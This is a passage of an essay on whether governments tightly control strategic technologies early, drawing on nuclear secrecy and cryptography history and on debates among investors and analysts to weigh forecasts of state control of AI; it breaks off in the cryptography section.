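# Are strategic technologies always tightly governed at first? The historical record and its limits as a guide to AI

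## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Governments have long tried to control certain technologies, or at least keep them from rivals. They have banned exports, made research secret, licensed laboratories and, in the case of the atomic bomb, built the technology themselves. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) draw a general rule from this history: states take tight control of any technology with strategic value early in its life. AI plainly has strategic value, they reason, so states will take control of it too. If the rule is sound, the current arrangement, in which private companies develop most of the leading systems, will not last.

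Much depends on what "strategic", "tight" and "early" mean.

### Three definitions

A strategic technology is one that people expect to change a state's military or economic power enough for the government to treat it as a matter of national interest. Microchips qualify because phones, cars and missiles all need them. Electric toasters are useful, but they don't affect a state's power enough to qualify.

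Tight governance means binding state limits on who may develop, own, publish or export a technology. A rule requiring carmakers to get government permission to develop an engine, or to send the drawings abroad, would count. Driving tests and seat-belt laws are also binding, but they do not count because they are ordinary safety rules and do not stop anyone from designing an engine. Voluntary schemes do not count either, because firms can abandon their promises when they like.

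"Early" here means within ten years of a technology's first working demonstration. The choice of ten years has no basis in law or theory. With a longer window, more cases of control would count as early, and with a shorter one, fewer would, so a conclusion that held only at exactly ten years would deserve little weight.

### What makes a technology strategic

Officials have used the word "strategic" for decades without agreeing on what earns it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to fix its meaning with a formula:

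strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a thing's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a transaction, so firms and individual armed services, acting in their own interests, will give it too little attention. Nationalization here means the degree to which the benefit or harm falls on one nation rather than on its rivals, not state ownership.

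The three terms are multiplied, so if any one is zero, the product is zero. Machine guns are essential to an infantry platoon, but Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic because most countries can easily make or buy them. The international fusion project ITER is important and very hard to duplicate, but it also scores zero because its gains would spread to every country.

The externalities that make an asset strategic arise in three ways. With aircraft engines, the advantages of experience and scale compound until latecomers can hardly enter the market, and the cost of catching up deters private investors. Railways between 1850 and 1890 benefited so many other industries that no railway company could collect more than part of the gain. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, but they came mostly from Chile, and a British blockade cut them off. Oil and microchips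 combine all three patterns. Ding and Dafoe think AI does too, but that its resemblance to the railways matters most, because AI can improve work across so much of the economy.

In Ding and Dafoe's account, no technology is strategic by nature. They attach dates to their examples (electricity from 1890 to 1920, radar from 1930 to 1945) because a technology's importance to rivalry between states rises and falls. Their formula measures how badly a technology needs attention from the top of the state, and that attention can take the form of a subsidy. They warn against inferring any particular policy from the label "strategic". They also note that nuclear weapons may score low where states have already taken full account of the externalities. A complete state monopoly could therefore lower a technology's score, which makes the formula a poor way to choose cases for testing a claim about state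 control.

The argument most easily goes wrong in the choice of cases. Someone asked to name strategic technologies will probably think of the atomic bomb, the spy satellite and the cipher machine, which are memorable partly because governments restricted them. If technologies are on the list because governments controlled them, finding that governments controlled everything on the list shows nothing. Equally important technologies that nobody restricted are left off. The definition given above carries some of the same risk, because it refers to how a government treats a technology. It avoids circularity only because a government can treat a technology as a national interest by funding it, teaching it or boasting about it, without limiting who may have it. The evidence that a technology was strategic has to come from what generals, ministers and manufacturers expected of it, or from its effect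 on output and firepower, rather than from the controls.

A test of the claim that relied on official lists of strategic technologies would include some of little consequence and miss some that mattered. Ding and Dafoe examined the many lists of critical technologies that Americans drew up in the 1980s and early 1990s, when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States. A federal panel founded in 1990 to identify critical technologies gave no criteria and relied on the judgement of its 13 members. In 1986 the government had declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although many standard machine tools were available from several countries and posed no risk of dependence. The Pentagon overlooked a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets until November 1988, when the fibre's only producer announced that it was closing.

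### What a state can do

A government that wants control of a technology has five main instruments.

- It can own the technology. The state builds the plants or takes them over, and everyone else works on the technology as its employee or contractor, or not at all. In 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants, laboratories, equipment and staff of the wartime bomb project, an episode that an opinion piece carried by the website OODA Loop retells as a warning against nationalizing AI.
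- It can classify knowledge. A legal order restricts information to people whom the state has cleared, and those who pass it on face punishment.
- It can control exports. A firm needs a licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, though it may still sell freely at home. In the 1970s the United States aimed rules of this kind at the Soviet Union's access to high-performance computers, according to *Mind the Gap* (2024).
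- It can license developers. Nobody may work on the technology without a permit, and the state can attach conditions to the permit or withdraw it.
- It can steer as the main buyer. The state forbids nothing but pays for so much of the output that firms design to its wishes. In 1965 the Apollo moon programme and the Minuteman missile programme used more than 95 per cent of all the chips made, according to *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024).

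Government purchases alone do not amount to tight governance, because they influence a firm without restricting it. A chipmaker in 1965 could still look for other customers, and eventually found them. A reporting requirement alone is not tight governance either, since it tells the state what a firm is doing but leaves the firm free to do it. These instruments also have no sharp boundaries between them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range that starts with reporting, moves through conditions on release and then classified development in secure facilities, and ends with formal seizure of a company.

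A binding rule also doesn't always achieve its purpose. Experts can take their knowledge to another country, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which treats cryptography and satellites as precedents for AI, gives this as a reason why controls on AI could become largely ineffective over time. Tight governance, as defined here, depends on what the law forbids and not on whether it is successfully enforced, and an argument from history needs to keep the two separate.

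### Three claims that pass for one

People who say that governments always control strategic technologies may mean any of the following.

1. The early-control claim: governments tightly govern every strategic technology within ten years of its first working demonstration.
2. The eventual-authority claim: every strategic technology comes under state authority sooner or later, at least in its military uses.
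3. The AI forecast: governments will tightly govern AI.

The eventual-authority claim is the much weaker of the two historical claims. It sets no deadline, leaves out civilian uses, and requires only authority, whereas the early-control claim requires binding limits on who may develop, own, publish or export. For example, any firm may design a lorry, but armies buy lorries to their own specifications and decide who drives them where. The state therefore has full authority over military lorries, even though nobody would call lorries a tightly governed technology. A state commands its own army, so it will have some authority over whatever the army uses, which makes the eventual-authority claim close to true by definition.

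The two claims also differ in what could refute them. The early-control claim covers every strategic technology, so a single one that went uncontrolled for its first ten years would refute it. No such example can refute the eventual-authority claim, because its defenders can always reply that control is still on the way.

Neither claim by itself yields the AI forecast. If the eventual-authority claim is true, some government will one day decide how its own forces use AI, but anyone might still be free to train, sell and publish a model. The early-control claim comes closer, but it supports the forecast only if AI is strategic in the same sense as the earlier technologies and resembles them in whatever led governments to act. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after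 s successes in n trials. If a hypothetical ten out of ten earlier technologies fitted the claim, the chance that the next one would fit is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If seven out of ten fitted, it is 8/12, or about 67 per cent. The rule also assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, and people dispute whether AI is.

It is also unclear when the ten years should start for AI. Histories of AI commonly begin with the Dartmouth Conference of 1956. If the ten years run from the first working programs of that decade, they ended in the 1960s without a licensing regime for AI research, and AI is itself a counterexample to the early-control claim. If they run from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, they end in 2030. Anyone who infers the forecast from the early-control claim has to choose the later date and justify it.

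### Who makes the claim

Versions of the argument circulated well before the present generation of AI. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote that governments had become the primary actors in nuclear technology and oil "relatively rapidly", and he expected machine learning to set off a similar race. This is close to the early-control claim, and it rests on two examples. Jade Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* makes a more careful claim about strategic general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy. Leung argues that they follow "a distinct pattern of politics" among the state, firms and researchers, and that one can use this pattern to predict the politics of AI. Such a pattern may include control without starting with it.

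The same history can also make AI look unusual. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observed that private firms were developing powerful AI with very little government oversight, and called this a departure from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Hastings-Woodhouse planned for a government takeover of the most advanced AI work but took no position on how likely one was. Someone who accepts the early-control claim would take this departure to mean that control is overdue, while someone who doubts the claim would count it as evidence against the claim.

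The best-known statement of the claim comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who made it first on a podcast in December 2024 and again in a *New York Times* interview in January 2025. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints a long extract from the interview. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in Washington in May 2024. By Andreessen's account, the officials said that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies", which the government would directly regulate and control, and that there would be no start-ups. The two investors objected that nobody could ban open-source AI, since it was only mathematics and code on the internet. Andreessen recalled the officials replying, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and adding that they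 would do the same for mathematics or AI if necessary.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's story on the same podcast, in an episode of 19 December 2024. Fortune (2024) and Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* both covered the episode. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman said. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other AI companies, but nobody there had proposed letting only a few firms build AI in return for obedience.

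The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since Altman could speak only for meetings he attended. Both men had interests at stake. OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three large companies in the plan Andreessen described, while Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by funding start-ups. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that the firm had backed the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, and that Andreessen had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023. It also noted that nobody outside the meetings knew who else was present or how they remembered it. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, the page for the original podcast, adds that Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump's campaign, and that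 he and his wife had invested in The Free Press. The administration's public measures were also milder than the plan Andreessen described. Its executive order of October 2023 covered matters such as sharing safety-test results, and set no rules on who could found a company.

Even if Andreessen remembered every word correctly, his story would show only that some officials in 2024 believed in the precedent and meant to act on it. It would not show that they had their history right (whether the United States ever classified whole areas of physics is a question for the nuclear case) or that their plan could have worked. The administration left office in January 2025 without trying it. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, still endorsed the story in March 2026, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

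Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, has also used the nuclear comparison against Andreessen. During a public quarrel in March 2024, he asked whether Andreessen would have made the Manhattan Project open source (Fortune, 2024).

Jared Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues from the history of five technologies. In Grogan's account, the state built nuclear weapons from the start. It paid for the academic research behind the internet and now runs classified networks apart from the public one. It defined space launch and later let in private companies under licence. It regulated privately built telephone networks, then required access to them. It classed cryptography as a munition and demanded copies of the keys. Grogan concludes that, by different routes, every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that alters the power of states has come under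 government authority "in national security applications".

With that qualifier, Grogan is defending the eventual-authority claim, and the examples show how easily a case can satisfy it. Classified military networks did not limit anyone else's use of the internet. Grogan concedes that the government lost the practical fight over cryptography, but still counts the case as a fit because the government had established the principle that it was entitled to access. Grogan treats the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic the same way, writing that the pattern does not depend on how the courts decide it, so it is hard to see what would count as a misfit. Grogan also thinks governments will get what they want from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, since no vendor can withdraw such a model from the state. That may well be right, but a government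 that relies on such a model has secured its own access without excluding anyone else, which is nearly the opposite of tight governance.

Erik Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, asks who should hold such power. Torenberg, who works at Andreessen Horowitz, imagines that in 1945 a private, venture-backed company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Its head, J. Robert Oppenheimer, tells President Truman, who says the government will buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer agrees to supply only one, with a switch that disarms it near any population centre, while McBombalds keeps an arsenal without that restriction. Few readers will want Truman to accept these terms. Torenberg infers that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive believes, a private company should not set conditions on the government's military use of it. He grants that the United States will not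 always be the most responsible steward, but says it is up to critics to name a better one.

This argument is about what should happen, and it relies on the example of a single technology. It also depends on the premise that AI is a kind of weapon. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who takes the contrary view that AI is "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity". Few people think a government should command every use of electricity just because armies need it too. Torenberg, like Andreessen, is an investor, and their firm has backed xAI, a competitor of the company that the essay criticizes. The two colleagues disagree less than they appear to, because Andreessen objects to the state deciding who may build AI, while Torenberg defends its right to decide how its own forces use what others have built.

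Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also sees a recurring pattern, and wants governments to break it. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings "calls for far-reaching political controls", always in the name of safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth. For AI, these range from Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies to reported talks between officials and AI firms about public shareholdings. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft", and opposes both. Thierer argues that state control stifles competition, makes companies seek political favour, weakens the country against its rivals and gives officials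 influence over what people may read and say.

Thierer's account describes recurring demands for control, but such demands often fail. Thierer credits the success of American computing and the internet to governments that left entrepreneurs free to experiment. If that is correct, it counts against the early-control claim. The main example on the other side is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which fixed airline routes and fares. President Carter sent the economist Alfred Kahn to reform the board, but Kahn concluded that it served the airlines better than their passengers and helped to abolish it. The board was created in the late 1930s, more than thirty years after the first powered flight, and it regulated prices and competition, not who could build an aeroplane.

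## How well does nuclear technology fit the claim?

Nuclear technology fits the early-control claim closely and is the best case for it. By Andreessen's account, the White House officials had roughly this example in mind when they spoke of classifying physics. But the American government took control later than many people suppose, and a group of physicists tried to impose secrecy before any government wanted it.

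### From a Berlin laboratory to the US Army

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. No army had asked for the experiment, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed the result. Each fission released a great deal of energy. If it also released neutrons, these could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used in a power station or a bomb.

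Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The first state secret in the field therefore predates the discovery of fission, and it covered a method that did not work.

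By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, urging colleagues to keep fission research quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold the papers back.

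Under their plan, physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark would send papers to the journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. The cooperating laboratories would share copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did an American group in Washington, but Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. A news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the main discovery. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.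 Both governments then started research programmes.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. Fission had the same military promise everywhere, so the difference must have come largely from the war.

The American government formed a uranium committee that October, and Szilard hoped it would take charge of secrecy. But on 27 April 1940, an admiral observing one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. The government would not impose any itself. Sixteen months after the discovery of fission, the United States still had no binding limits on who could study it or publish research on it.

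The physicists did as the admiral suggested. Szilard had already withheld a paper on reactor design. Columbia held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that ordinary graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him all papers on fission, and a committee of physicists decided which could be published. Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, that the government neither urged this scheme nor took part in it. The scheme was voluntary, so it does not count as tight governance.

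The censorship may still have achieved more than many of the official controls that came later. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing Columbia's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the censorship also had a large gap. The *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 carried a letter from two Berkeley scientists who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission.

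Binding control came gradually. In June 1940, as France fell, President Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), run mostly by civilian scientists, which took over the uranium work. In August the NDRC adopted the Army's and Navy's rules for classified information. It also told each researcher only what his own task required. According to Quist, the scientists in charge introduced this practice, which people usually blame on the generals, to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. In March 1942 Roosevelt authorized an Army-led project in a short note, which Wellerstein reproduces in *Documents from Restricted Data*. The Army took over on 17 June.

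The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, according to the Nuclear Museum, and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. It built its own laboratories, factories and towns. Control extended even to people who had never heard of the project. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or cyclotrons, according to *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017). The first bomb exploded in a New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

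### What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did

After the war, the U.S. Congress kept nearly all of these controls through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law on 1 August. The Act moved the programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and restricted ownership, development, export and publication.

- The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, including any that a private laboratory might make in future. It also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
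- Nobody could build or run a device powered by atomic energy without a licence, and the Commission could issue no licence until it had sent Congress a report on that use and waited ninety days. Research needed no licence.
- Nobody could export fissionable material or help to produce it abroad. Even uranium ore, once out of the ground, needed a licence to change hands.
- Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission.

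The most unusual provision created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is what officials call "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, until the government releases it. If a physicist with no government contract had worked out a better way to enrich uranium, he would have had no clearance to possess his own discovery. The law did not forbid him to make it, but he could not share it. Anyone who shared Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used against the United States, or to a foreign nation's advantage, faced up to ten years in prison, and could be sentenced to death if he intended to injure the country.

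Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two, and in early 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. Quist judges that the resulting controls went further than any Congress has imposed before or since, which would make nuclear technology the most extreme example in American law rather than a typical strategic technology.

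### Loosening for industry, tightening for enrichment

Congress began to relax the 1946 law just over five years after passing it. *Public Law 235* (1951) let the Commission share some Restricted Data with other countries. By then American companies were interested in nuclear power stations, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of the atom. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private firms to own reactors under licence. It also changed the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 law, officials had to be sure that publication would not "adversely affect" national defence and security, and they could rarely be sure of that for a technical report. Under the new law, they had to judge only whether publication carried "undue risk".

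The change had quick results. According to Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, reviewers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, read 30,773 secret reports between April 1955 and February 1956, released 10,916 and moved another 8,574 to a lower level of secrecy. In August 1955, American scientists presented much of the newly released material at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Companies with a civilian use for data that were still secret could apply for permits to see them.

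The fuel remained state property until 1964. In August of that year Congress deleted the finding that national security required the government to own it, according to the legal notes on the website CustomsMobile. Firms could now own their fuel, but they still needed the state's permission to have it because the same law left the Commission's regulatory powers unchanged.

Controls on centrifuge enrichment, by contrast, started loose and tightened later. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the rare isotope that fissions easily, and it was potentially a cheaper way to make reactor fuel and bombs. In the 1950s German and Dutch teams were developing centrifuges commercially, and the National Security Archive describes their programmes as unclassified and "completely uncontrolled". Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* reports that, under US pressure,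 both countries and Britain adopted a common secrecy policy in 1960. In the United States, the Commission had given four companies permits for private centrifuge research. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked them to stop, and all four did. The secrecy did not prevent A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology, which later spread to Iran and North Korea.

The rule that private ideas can be state secrets is still in force. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared that information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data even though private parties had produced it. The system still rests on the 1954 Act (Federal Register, 2018).

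In March 1950, the Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and *Scientific American* cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. The government has gone to court only once to enforce the rule against a private party who refused to comply. That was in 1979, when another magazine, *The Progressive*, planned its own article on the hydrogen bomb. A federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against publication, but the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. No higher court has decided whether the state may suppress an idea that a private citizen has worked out without access to secrets.

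The government had also been careless with its own documents. In early 1973, about 25 reviewers at Los Alamos went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, about 470 per person per day, and released more than half of them. Congress's auditors later found that 6 per cent of those had been released by mistake. In May 1979, while the *Progressive* case was still before the court, a researcher looking for material on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapon-design report on the open shelves of the laboratory's library. The same person had found one there a year earlier.

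### Did the United States classify whole areas of physics?

Andreessen's officials reportedly said that it did, and some contemporaries would have agreed. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the declassification system, wrote in 1950 that "considerable portions" of physics, chemistry, mathematics, biology, medicine and metallurgy were advancing under legally imposed secrecy. The answer depends on how broadly one defines an "area".

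A committee of seven scientists under Richard Tolman made the first attempt to decide which of the Manhattan Project's knowledge could be released, and reported to the project's head in November 1945. It divided the knowledge into three classes. Basic science, general-purpose instruments, medical research and elementary reactor theory could be released at once. The nuclear properties of important isotopes and the workings of the production plants should wait until the international situation was clearer. Weapon designs, stockpiles and production figures should stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished. The committee assumed that the large parts of science with no direct connection to atomic energy would remain free of secrecy rules.

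Practice was stricter for a while. Manley blamed a "postwar fear psychosis" in which anything to do with the atom had to be secret. Until September 1948, the Commission did not officially recognize any fields in which its own laboratories could work openly from the start. In 1949, 60 per cent of the 1,250 papers it released no longer had to pass through the central office.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists what the government released and in which year. The table draws on that list and, for the last three subjects, on the department's estimates as Quist reports them.

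| Subject | Release |
|---|---|
| Applied mathematics from the bomb project | 1946, if the worked examples were not secret; more generally in 1948 |
| Particle accelerators, radiation counters and similar instruments | 1946 |
| Elementary reactor theory | 1946 and 1947, with further parts in 1948 and 1950 |
| Nuclear data, such as how readily an isotope absorbs neutrons | In part from 1946; nearly all in 1959 |
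| Controlled fusion | In 1955, only that a programme existed and where; the rest in 1959 |
| Civilian nuclear power | Mostly from 1955; complete by 1959 |
| Separation of uranium isotopes | About half by 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About half by 1993 |

Controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei, comes closest to what the officials described. It was a field of research with a peaceful purpose, and for several years the American government kept practically all of its work on it secret. Isotope separation is another candidate, though it is closer to engineering. Nuclear physics as a whole does not qualify, because university physicists worked openly with cyclotrons after 1946 and published on most of the periodic table. Only certain numbers for uranium, plutonium and a few other materials stayed secret. One of these, the neutron absorption of carbon, which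 Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold in 1940, was still partly secret ten years later.

The department has also estimated that all the basic science was public by 1953. But according to its own list, most of the remaining nuclear data came out only in 1959, and some figures for lithium in 1961, so the estimate is right only if nuclear data don't count as basic science. The closure of basic science lasted about eight years after the war by the department's estimate and about fifteen by its list, both far shorter than the Cold War.

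Physics probably looked most closed during the war. A wartime TIME report said that so little new, non-secret research was being done that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Much of this decline happened because physicists joined military projects and accepted secrecy as a condition of the work.

The officials reportedly thought they could classify mathematics too, and the table shows a partial precedent. The project kept some of its mathematical methods secret until 1946, including ways of calculating shock waves, but it had developed them in its own laboratories and had never published them. Nothing in the list shows the government classifying a branch of mathematics that was already in textbooks. The first set of releases, in 1946, included everything that scientists outside the project had already published.

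### What control achieved

The secrecy worked well against the public and the enemy, but not against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed its secrets to Moscow, and the Commission learned of this only on 2 February 1950. The Soviet Union had already tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Espionage helped, though nobody can say precisely how much time it saved. Soviet physicists had also been interested in fission since 1939, and they learned the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

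The people who designed the system expected little more from it than delay. The Tolman Committee, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought close control sensible if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. Half a century later, an official review concluded that secrecy can delay a country's first nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it, and that it does more to slow the development of advanced ones. A few years' delay can matter a great deal, but it falls well short of a monopoly.

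Secrecy also caused problems that its designers had not intended. The Manhattan Project's need-to-know rule delayed the work at least once. In 1947 and 1948, Commission officials kept documents about radiation experiments on human beings secret because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment, rather than to keep information from the Soviet Union.

The attempt to control the technology internationally failed completely. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the attempt from the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would manage all dangerous atomic activities, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet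 Union replied within days with its own plan, named after the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, which would have banned and destroyed the bombs first. The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", because the two powers distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and because by mid-1946 the American government no longer hoped for success.

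This failure to reach an international agreement helped keep the domestic controls in place. The 1946 Act banned exchanging information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until effective international safeguards existed. Without an agreement there were none, so the ban stood until Congress amended the Act.

### Why control came so early

Nuclear technology fits the early-control claim on timing, whatever start date is used. The Army took charge three and a half years after the discovery of fission, and the Atomic Energy Act followed four years later. If the start date is instead the first working reactor, in December 1942, or the first bomb, tight control was already in place. The claim also holds whether "early" means within five years or within ten.

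The reasons for the fit give less support to a general rule. The American state paid for nearly all the work, so it could impose secrecy through contracts and clearances on people who had agreed to work for it. Hardly any private industry existed to object. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear in its first years, so strict control meant giving up little obvious economic benefit. When companies did want reactors, Congress loosened the controls within a few years. Where firms started on their own, as with the Dutch and German centrifuges, the work was uncontrolled until the United States intervened.

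The materials made enforcement much easier as well. A physicist cannot make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however much he knows, and in the 1940s producing either took an enormous plant that only a government was likely to build. The Commission could hand out small amounts for research and medicine and ensure nobody received enough for a weapon. Even with what Fuchs passed on, the Soviet Union still had to build such plants. Centrifuges worried American officials because they could make the plants smaller and cheaper.

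The war also makes it hard to tell how much control strategic value alone would have produced. The ten months between October 1939, when the American government set up its uranium committee, and August 1940, when the NDRC adopted military secrecy rules, give some idea. Officials already knew from Szilard and Albert Einstein that a bomb might be possible, but they left secrecy to the physicists until after the fall of France.

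## How long did governments keep control of cryptography and satellites?

Cryptography (the science of secret writing) and satellites are both defence-first technologies, meaning that states developed them for military and intelligence purposes before firms found civilian uses for them. Cryptography is much harder for a state to control than nuclear weapons, because making a cipher takes only mathematics and no material like plutonium that a government can guard. Satellites fall somewhere in between because they need a large rocket.

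The American government dominated cryptographic research until 1976 and restricted exports of strong encryption until 2000. It has loosened and tightened its controls on satellites several times, and some of those controls are still in force.

### What public-key encryption does

A traditional cipher uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. The two correspondents have to agree on the key beforehand and keep it secret, so an army with a thousand outposts needs couriers, code books and guards. This is manageable for a government but not for a shop that wants to take card payments from strangers.

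Public-key encryption gives each person a pair of keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the private key will unscramble it, so two people who have never met can write to each other in secret. The method depends on calculations that are easy to do but very slow to reverse. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233 takes a moment, while finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. If each prime had hundreds of digits, finding them from their product was far beyond any computer of the time. In RSA, the best-known version, the product is part of the public key, but working out the private key requires the two primes.

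Public-key methods are slow, so programs normally use them only to send a short traditional key, which then encrypts the message. The fights between officials and firms over key lengths in the 1990s were mostly about these traditional keys.

### The end of a near-monopoly

Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government did serious research on ciphers. The leading groups worked in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and at GCHQ, its British counterpart. The American government also classed encryption as a weapon. Until 1983, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the State Department's Munitions List covered every cryptography product, so exporting one required a licence.

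In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, showed that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ told the NSA but kept the work secret from everyone else until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University had the same idea independently and published it in 1976, six years after Ellis's discovery. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method.

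Cryptography is better described as a defence-first technology that outsiders reinvented than as a commercial one, though this history explains why sources disagree about its origins. Grogan describes it as commercially developed, which fits the products that companies sold in the 1990s. Leung's *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* traces it to the NSA and similar agencies, which for decades employed nearly all the researchers. The state had created the field before those companies entered it, and even its most famous "academic" discovery was first made inside an intelligence agency.

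Public-key encryption also fits the early-control claim, though only just. For the whole decade after 1976, American firms needed a licence to export most encryption, and this requirement did restrict them. But the rule was older than the invention, and inside the United States anyone could study, build and use public-key encryption. Attempts to stop people publishing it did not last.

### Attempts to restrain the researchers

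The NSA first approached the funders of cryptographic research. In 1977 it told Fred Weingarten, who ran computer research at the National Science Foundation, that federal law gave it exclusive control of cryptographic work. Weingarten challenged this, and the agency settled for reviewing grant proposals. The foundation warned that even these reviews would not work well, because the results that troubled the NSA tended to emerge by accident in theoretical computer science.

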